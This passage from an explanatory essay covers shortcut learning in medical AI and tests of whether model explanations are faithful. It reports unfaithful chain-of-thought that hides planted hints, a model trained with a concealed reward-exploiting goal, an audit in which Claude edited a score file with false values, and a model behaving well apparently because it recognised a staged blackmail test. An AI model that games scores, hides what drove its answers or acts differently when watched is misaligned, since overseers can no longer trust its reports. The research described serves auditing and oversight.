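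None of this shows that GPT-5 ignores an image when it has one. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image about half the time. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

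In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six collections of questions about images and videos. Without the images and videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. Some of that is luck, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions would keep two-thirds of a 75% score. More convincingly, they trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those of someone who had seen the scan. A high score on that collection is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

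The models also rarely mentioned that anything was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed urgent conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, from these missing images. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be frightened by a baseless diagnosis.

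### How common shortcuts are

Case reports show that an AI model can be highly accurate for bad reasons, but they cannot show how many models are. Similarly, a report that one patient had a seizure after taking a drug gives doctors a reason to watch for seizures, but not a rate. Researchers look where they expect trouble, and they seldom publish a paper about a model in which they found nothing wrong. DeGrave and his colleagues, for example, deliberately studied models whose training data was close to the worst possible.

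Asadi and colleagues took three collections of questions and removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions, but that doesn't show that three-quarters of them were faulty. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. The remaining questions were also ones the models tended to get wrong, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4%, worse than guessing, on the microscopy questions with the images.

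Researchers at Harvard Medical School tested four models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* reports that accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Kun-Hsing Yu, the senior author, attributes the gaps to models detecting these characteristics from the tissue and relying on patterns linked to them. The 29% figure does not measure how often the models used such shortcuts, because a gap can have other causes and a shortcut that works equally well for every group would not produce one.

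A University of Warwick team came closer to measuring shortcuts themselves, using more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. As Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* explains, a model meant to detect BRAF gene mutations might instead detect microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that often accompanies them. When the team looked only at tumours with that instability, so that it could no longer serve as a clue, accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while the tumour grade pathologists already assign gave about 75% by itself. The team found that high scores frequently depended on shortcuts, which is worrying, but neither group studied a representative sample of the models hospitals use, so the overall rate of shortcut use is still unknown.

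### Whether wider testing would have been enough

Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that these models were poorly tested, and that better tests would have exposed them without explaining how they worked. Researchers often call models with shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language, and his case offers some support for this reply. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Hiding the face was enough to expose him, without any study of his brain.

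The recent medical cases fit this reply best. Researchers exposed the flaws in the language models by removing the images, and those in the cancer models by testing them on one group of tumours at a time. The language models' explanations would have misled the researchers, because they described details of images the models had not been given.

Testing the horse classifier on photographs without tags would also have exposed its reliance on them, since it would presumably have failed on many of the horses it had recognised by the tag. Cutting out a tag and watching the answer change is itself a way of observing behaviour, so Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far when they argue that observing a model's behaviour does not work because the tags went unnoticed for almost a decade. The delay shows that nobody thought of the right test. A heatmap suggested to the researchers that the classifier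 was using the tag, and the edited photographs then proved it.

Testing the COVID-19 models in another country revealed the problem, but perhaps only part of it. DeGrave and colleagues found that a model could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both sets of scans. If more men than women were infected in both places, a model that used sex as a clue would score better than chance in both. That shortcut would stop working wherever men and women were infected at equal rates, and it would give the doctor no new information, because she already knows her patient's sex.

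Of these cases, the pneumonia model's error would have been the hardest to expose by testing. Records from more hospitals would probably have confirmed the asthma rule, because doctors elsewhere also hurry to treat asthmatics. Researchers would have had to send some asthmatics home at random and count the deaths, which no ethics committee should allow. A careful critic could still have objected without looking inside any model, because the records showed who died after treatment and the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. That objection would have applied to every group of patients whom doctors treat differently, without identifying the groups. Doctors could identify one by reading the rule, because they knew enough about asthma to find it absurd. They might well have accepted an equally dangerous rule about an obscure blood test.

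## Experiments on whether explanations match what a model computes

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma rule because they could read it. A neural network has no such rules to read, so people must rely on explanations from a separate method or from the model itself. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. It differs from plausibility, which is how far people find the explanation coherent and convincing. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation may still not match how the model reached its decision.

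A radiologist who approves of the shading on a scan confirms that it makes medical sense, but not that the shaded pixels affected the model's score. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something it should reflect, such as the model or its input, and see whether the explanation changes too.

### How saliency maps work

Researchers also call heatmaps, like the one that gave away the horse classifier's tag, saliency maps. The simplest method takes the model's score S for an image x and calculates the gradient,

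E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which is how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For an image of two pixels and a model S = 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map is (5, 0.1), so the first pixel appears bright and the second nearly black.

The gradient can miss a feature that matters. The small network from the discussion of proofs, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), outputs 0.5 at x = 0.8. A slight change in x doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, even though the output depends only on x. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, such as a blank image, and adds up the gradient along the path between them. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 until x reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the method attributes 0.5, the whole output, to x. Both results are correct because the gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, while integrated gradients measures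 how the output came to differ from the baseline output. A radiologist looking at a coloured scan probably wouldn't know which of the two it showed.

The gradient method has many variants. One multiplies the gradient by the input. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLUs. GradCAM calculates the gradient with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels.

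### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a useful map must depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its maps should look quite different from the trained network's.

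| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but positive and negative values no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation, and its combination with GradCAM | Hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation also did badly in a second experiment. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. On a chest scan, such a map might trace the ribs and lungs whether or not the model could read scans.

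The methods in the third row of the table are misleading for a simpler reason. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0. Multiplying them by any gradient gives 0, so the shape of the digit stays visible even when the weights are random. After randomising several blocks of a network's layers, Adebayo and colleagues could still see the outline of a bird in some maps.

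*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, showing that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for trained networks differed from those for random ones. Both it and the plain gradient passed this version of the test.

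Neither result can prove that a map is correct. The random-weights test can show that a method ignores the model, but a program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, since new weights would give new dots. The pictures with two objects are better evidence because the researchers knew which object the map should highlight, but with real scans nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

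The best way to confirm an explanation is to edit the input, as researchers did when they cut the tag out of the horse pictures. But an edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the edit itself. And if the tag and the rider were each enough for the answer "horse", removing only one would not change the answer, even though the classifier used both. Maps that score each part of an input separately have a similar problem with parts that matter together. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both. Separate scores for each word cannot show that the match mattered.

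### Adding 36 and 59

Language models can explain themselves in words, which are easier to follow than a heatmap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared one such explanation with the model's internal activity. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that looks for patterns of activity corresponding to recognisable concepts and traces how one pattern leads to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

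When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. Claude's explanation is plausible and describes a correct method, but it isn't faithful to what the model computed. This matters to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, though not to someone who only wants to check the sum. An error in the rough path could produce 85 or 105, with the last digit right, and the schoolbook account gives no reason to expect that.

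In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, another team reports that three mid-sized language models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix and add two numbers by combining their helices. The team checked this by altering the models' activity. The two accounts may be compatible, since position along a helix could encode a number's rough size and position around it the last digit. But they concern different models and came from different methods, so neither shows how language models add in general.

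Anthropic also found faithful reasoning. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, its activity included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. On a harder problem, which required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing steps that would lead to that answer. Finding a step is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Anthropic adds that some of what the method captures may be an artefact of the tools. It took a person several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

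### Planted hints

Tracing is too slow for long answers, so researchers have looked for ways to test a model's written reasoning from outside. Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in questions and checked whether such models admitted using them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out one version of the experiment:

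1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is one of the other options, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the professor.

If the model switches to the hinted answer and then argues for it purely on the merits, its explanation apparently leaves out what caused the switch. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers, with disclosure rates as low as 25%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

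Such a rate needs some correction because language models answer partly at random and would sometimes have switched answers without a hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of them, a rate of 25%. If it would have moved to the same answer by chance on 40 of the 200, the hint caused only 160 switches, and the model mentioned the hint in 50 of those, or 31%, which is still less than a third. Researchers can estimate the 40 by asking each question twice without a hint.

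*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might have led the model to reconsider option C, and the argument it then wrote might have decided its answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but the steps in it would be real. A model may also mention the professor without being influenced by him. The paper warns that simply searching the text for words about the hint can therefore mislead.

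The results also depend on which text researchers search, because some models produce a long passage of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search in which 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. A user who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, while a monitor with access to the reasoning usually could. The search measured how often the hint was mentioned, not how often the model admitted being influenced by it.

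Researchers can also test written reasoning by tampering with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same when half the steps are missing, those steps probably did not determine it. If a planted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on that step. Tampering would probably make little difference on a sum such as 36 + 59, because the model can add the numbers without writing anything. A 2026 study cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found models settling on an answer early and then writing more reasoning that no longer affected it.

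The results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* mentions a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length, though the comparison used only one kind of hint, which played on the models' tendency to agree with the user. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether someone reading the reasoning can detect what they need to know. A model's written reasoning might include every step it took but omit the fact a monitor is looking for. The hospital could not tell from a single faithfulness percentage which of these failures to expect.

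### Reading and changing a model's activity

Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple test for one concept in that list. To build a probe, researchers can average the activity caused by inputs that involve the concept and subtract the average for other inputs. The result is a direction, and the probe measures how far new activity points in that direction.

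Suppose engineers build a probe that can tell from the scan-reading tool's activity, with 99% accuracy, whether a scan came from the portable scanner. This proves that the information is present in the network, but not that the tool uses it to rank scans, since a network may contain much information that has no effect on its output. To test whether the tool uses it, the engineers would have to remove or reverse the portable-scanner direction in the tool's activity and run the rest of the network. If this changes the ranking and comparable changes in other directions don't, the tool probably relies on information about which scanner was used.

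Anthropic checked how Claude reached a two-step answer by changing its internal activity. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its activity first included Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the pattern for the state affected the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

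### The global workspace experiments

In July 2026 the group at Anthropic that had traced Claude's addition applied this kind of check much more widely. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that disposes a model to use a particular word, either immediately or later. If h is the activity at some layer, their method estimates how a small change in h affects the activity at the final layer, h_final, where the model chooses its words. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

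J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying J by the model's activity at a given moment, then applying the model's last step, gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the activity it picks out the J-space. They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. The comparison is controversial, but readers can judge the experiments without it.

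One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer matching the new pattern 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

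These results could also be explained if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", because the swap would then change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the animal first and then the number of legs.

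Researchers can also use the lens to distinguish the information a model holds from the information it uses for a given task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the language in the J-space for another. In a similar experiment, they changed the character count that the lens showed for a line of text.

| Task | Was the concept in the lens? | Did the swap change the result? |
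|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Break a new line at the right length | No | No |

The second row shows that a word can appear in the lens without determining what Claude writes. "Spanish" was plainly there, but Claude went on writing Spanish after the researchers replaced it with "French". The last row shows that the lens can also miss information Claude uses. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length somewhere, but no number appeared in the lens. These experiments used only eight and eleven passages, though the results were nearly uniform.

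The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense. The swaps also fail often. In a test that applied one swap to several questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, 76 of 192 attempts produced the matching answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

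Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and got similar results. This matters because he works outside Anthropic and tested another company's model. His account appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses. But on some of his prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the results on those prompts don't rule out the less interesting explanation. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory of this kind and thinks the lens roughly approximates it.

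When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and recall simple facts, but under the heaviest suppression its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its score on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, so it must have relied partly on the written steps. This may help reconcile the hint experiments with the view that a chain of thought is worth monitoring, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down but may need to write to solve a long problem. Nanda expects this need to shrink as models become able to do more steps without writing them down.

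### Searching for a hidden goal

Researchers can test whether these methods find real faults by planting a fault in a model. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in a blind auditing exercise, in which auditors had to discover a model's hidden goal. The model was a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but Anthropic reports that methods for examining its internal activity revealed patterns connected with getting high scores from the biased reward models.

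A blind search is a harder test than a demonstration, because auditors who know the goal can easily see signs of it in any long list of concepts. It also has a known right answer, unlike a search of an ordinary model. Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to a model with the same kind of goal, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared. Nanda was impressed, since finding the goal had originally taken many researchers some time. But he points out that training a model for one narrow purpose may keep that purpose constantly active in the model. A fault that arose by accident could leave much fainter signs.

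The lens has also been informative about a model with no planted fault. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance score, edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a probable sign that the model was trying to make the figures look genuine. The edit itself proves that the score was false, but this single word is much weaker evidence of a motive, because it might also appear when a model judges whether a target is achievable.

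The lens may help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model never made a threat. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these, it sometimes did. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect, but notes that suppressing a word's pattern also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes affects what it does next. He would treat such a sign as a reason to be moderately more suspicious.

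Nobody has yet measured how often the lens raises false alarms in ordinary use, and even a low rate could be a problem. For example, the test cited earlier by Seth and Sankarapu caught 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in a million answers the test would flag 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. The flags might help to choose which answers a person should read, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deception.

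Missed faults are harder to count. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, because well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as other automatic skills do.

### What a partial explanation is good for

Nanda defends the lens as a source of hypotheses. He does not expect it to flag everything important, and he says hardly any existing method for examining models would. An investigator can run it early, see that a model represents search results as fake, and then look for other evidence. The heatmap of the horse picture was useful in the same way.

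Several imperfect methods can also check one another if they do not make the same mistakes. Nanda finds it somewhat reassuring when the lens agrees with another technique, which turns a model's activity into sentences. He adds that both depend on how the model represents words, so they may make the same mistakes.

This defence seems right for claims that something did affect a decision. Suppose the benefits office tells a woman that three weeks of part-time work counted against her, and engineers confirm that removing those weeks from her file raises her score. The explanation is faithful about those weeks, and she can use it in her appeal even if the model also used twenty other facts. Experiments with people would have to test whether she would understand and use it in practice.

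The office cannot use the same explanation to show that her ethnicity played no part. It would need either a complete explanation or separate tests for the influence of ethnicity and of anything in her file that might be a proxy for it, such as her postcode. None of the methods described here fully explains a large model's decision, and most require access to the model's internal activity, which an outside auditor may not have.

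## Building models that decide by human concepts

A neural network's calculations are hard to explain afterwards, partly because nobody designed them for people to follow. Developers can instead build a model that people can follow, or train one to use concepts that people already have. This may make the model less accurate, and the model may also appear to use human concepts without using them as a person would.

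### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The kind that Caruana and colleagues used on their pneumonia patients adds up one curve for each fact about the patient:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here b is a starting value, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is a curve showing how many points each age adds. Logistic regression has the same form but allows only straight lines, so it cannot represent a risk that rises when body temperature is either very low or very high. When two facts matter in combination, developers can add a term such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. Fifty facts make 1,225 possible pairs, so developers have to keep only a few for the model to stay readable.

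Suppose a patient's score starts at −3, her age adds 1.0, her low blood pressure adds 0.8 and her asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.5, which the model converts into a risk of death of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma curve can set it to 0, which raises the predicted risk to about 23%. This removes the false reassurance, though the doctor still would not know the patient's true risk.

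Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that decide by human concepts for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She claims that such models are often just as accurate when the data form a table of meaningful facts. Grote and Buchholz describe her main example, COMPAS, a secret commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin proposed three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes, and reported that they were as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good reason not to accept a secret model, but perhaps neither predicts well, since two models can be equally accurate because the data don't allow better predictions.

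*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision requires an opaque model. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one. If so, accurate interpretable models may be scarce partly because few people try to build them.

In the pneumonia project, a readable model made of curves lost no accuracy, but logistic regression, which is also readable, had done much worse than neural networks on one earlier set of patients. A readable model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy if its form is too rigid, and a developer who tries only linear models may wrongly blame the loss on readability.

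Rudin's claim about tables does not carry over easily to images. The brightness of one pixel means little alone, and if a patient stands an inch to the left, nearly every pixel changes. Grote and Buchholz accept that opaque models usually predict best from images, as they do for protein shapes. They also note that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness must conflict with each other.

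One compromise for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts it has learned and shows which ones it matched. Barnett and colleagues built one for lumps in mammograms, and Grote and Buchholz report that its accuracy came close to the best available. A doctor can see which patches of tissue it matched but not why it counted them as alike, because the network that measures their similarity is as opaque as any other.

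### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains, developers train it on examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. For a model that grades arthritis in the knee, they might proceed as follows:

1. Doctors score each X-ray in a collection for bone spurs and for narrowing of the joint, and give it an overall grade.
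2. Developers train a network to predict the two scores from the X-ray.
3. They fit a simple formula that predicts the grade from the two scores.
4. For a new X-ray, the network supplies the scores and the formula turns them into a grade.

Suppose the formula is

grade = 0.8 × spur + 0.5 × narrowing.

If the network gives a knee 3 for spurs and 2 for narrowing, the grade is 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4. A doctor sees only a small spur on the X-ray and changes the 3 to a 1, so the grade falls to 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. She has corrected the decision without retraining anything, which a heatmap would not let her do. She also knows that the two scores produced the grade, because the formula uses nothing else.

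That knowledge is less useful if the scores don't measure what their names suggest. Suppose fluid in the joint should raise the grade by 0.4, but fluid isn't on the list of concepts. If developers train the network to predict both the concepts and the grade, it can learn to add 0.5 to the spur score whenever it detects fluid. A knee with fluid, a spur of 3 and narrowing of 2 then gets 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.8, the right grade. The doctor thinks the network has slightly overestimated the spur. She accurately corrects the spur score from 3.5 to 3, but this makes the grade wrong by lowering it to 3.4.

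Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* classifies it as a form of shortcut learning. The hidden information does not have to be medically relevant. If a network passed on a portable scanner's mark in this way, its decisions would still appear to rest entirely on spurs and narrowing.

Developers can reduce leakage, the hidden information a network passes along with its concepts, by letting the network pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" bottlenecks. They do not always end leakage, since a network can still flip an answer to encode something else. They also discard useful detail, such as the difference between a large spur and a small one.

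The concept embedding model instead gives each concept a list of numbers. Its inventors wanted to recover lost accuracy, but a longer list can hide more information beyond the concept itself. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for information about the final answer that leaks into the concepts and for information that leaks from one concept into another. They found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models.

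Not everyone thinks leakage is a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines a model with 22 outputs for named concepts and 500 unnamed ones. It argues that when a list of concepts is incomplete, nobody has said clearly in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. It adds that experts can still correct the concepts if developers train the model to respond well to corrections. Corrections matter because a doctor may care more about fixing a grade than about understanding it. But such a model could be less interpretable in the simple sense that a doctor who sees the 22 named concepts may be unable to predict its decision. She also couldn't rule out that some of the 500 unnamed outputs record which scanner took the picture.

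How much accuracy the model loses depends on the list of concepts. Without leakage, the knee model will be wrong by 0.4 for every patient with fluid, and more training won't help until someone adds fluid to the list. Developers can measure the loss by comparing the model with an unrestricted network on new X-rays. They should also have doctors correct the concept scores on those X-rays and check that the grades improve, because a leaky model can be about as accurate as the unrestricted network even when correcting its concept scores doesn't improve its grades.

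### Matching people's sense of what is alike

People cannot always name the concepts they use, but they can say which things seem alike. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained vision models to agree with such judgements. They used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most, leaving the two that seem most alike. The public THINGS collection contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

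A vision model can do the task too, because it turns each picture into a list of numbers. Researchers measure how similar two pictures are by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The model's odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, for how animal-like and how green the picture is. A lizard is (1, 3), a fern (0, 3) and a dog (3, 0). The lizard and the fern have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9, while the lizard and the dog have a similarity of only 3, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out. Most people would pick the fern. Doubling the first number in each list and halving the second raises the similarity of the lizard and the dog to 12 and lowers that of the lizard and the fern to 2.25, so the model then picks the fern. One of the real models placed lizards near plants and fruits because of their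 colour, texture or background.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already shown that adjusting a model's lists to fit people's choices improves its agreement with people on pictures left out of the training. Muttenthaler and colleagues went on to change the models themselves:

1. They adjusted the lists of one large model, the "teacher", to match the choices in THINGS, including an estimate of how unsure people were about each choice.
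2. They sorted about 1.3 million photographs into 500 groups and formed 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one group and one from another. The teacher judged every set, since paying people to do so would have cost too much.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The researchers then tested the models on new judgements from 473 people, a figure given in the 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. Random guessing would match people's choices about 33% of the time.

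| What the three pictures test | Match before training | Match after training | Match between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences, such as animal or plant | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between two categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models gained most on broad differences, where the weakest had done little better than guessing. They could agree with people more than people agreed with one another because the researchers scored the models against the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. On the broad comparisons, the models also became less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge.

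Accuracy on ordinary image tasks mostly rose too. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, the training helped in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. It also helped under distribution shift, raising accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that vision models usually misclassify. These results are hard to explain if the models had only memorised people's answers to one puzzle. However, human knowledge probably helps most when labelled examples are scarce, so the gain might be smaller for a tool trained on thousands of scans.

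Closer agreement with people does not show a radiologist why a tool ranked a particular scan first. It might make a shortcut less likely, because a scanner's mark is less useful to a model that groups scans by disease. But the people who contributed to THINGS judged everyday objects, and a hospital tool would need radiologists' judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people in different cultures may see different similarities, and that a perfect match may not be desirable because human judgement has flaws.

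### Rewarding sound steps

Language models can reason in words, so developers can train them on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their answers. Usually a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers, which can include bad reasoning. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2.

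To discourage such tricks, developers train a second model, a process reward model, to score each step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward. If q is the estimated probability that a step is correct, the reward for that step is

r = log q.

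A step with q = 0.9 lowers the total score by about 0.1, and a step with q = 0.1 lowers it by 2.3. No step can raise the total, so a model can also improve its score by writing fewer steps, unless developers adjust for length.

The scores are only as good as the labels behind them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of labels: people who judge each step, automated judges, and a cheaper method in which a model continues from a step many times and researchers count how often it reaches the right answer. This last method would label crossing out the sixes in 16/64 as a good step, because continuing from 1/4 leads to the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a step is correct from the probability that the solution will end well.

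Even careful human labels can mislead. Suppose a ten-step solution is correct until the eighth step, which is wrong. The last two steps have no clear label because they build on a mistake. A scorer that marked every step correct would be right about seven of the eight labelled steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this imbalance as one reason why current scorers often rate plausible but wrong steps highly. A language model trained against such a scorer may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns.

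Feedback on individual reasoning steps has had mixed results so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that it can be highly effective in mathematics. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of step rewards worked, in tests on models of three sizes and two sets of problems. Rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed substantially from those for logical inference. A developer who sees gains in mathematics therefore has little reason to expect them in medicine, where people would often disagree about which steps are sound.

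Some developers vary the weight of the step rewards. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), sound steps in a correct solution earn a bonus and unsound steps an equal penalty, both of which grow with the model's success rate on that problem. If the maximum is 0.5 and the model solves the problem in six of eight attempts, each step in a correct solution gains or loses 0.5 × 6/8 = 0.375. The step rewards stay small on hard problems so that the model is free to explore, and grow once it can reliably find the answer and only has to tidy its reasoning.

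Even a perfect scorer would judge only the written steps, which can omit what affected an answer, as the planted hints showed. A model could therefore learn to write flawless steps while still choosing its answer in another way.

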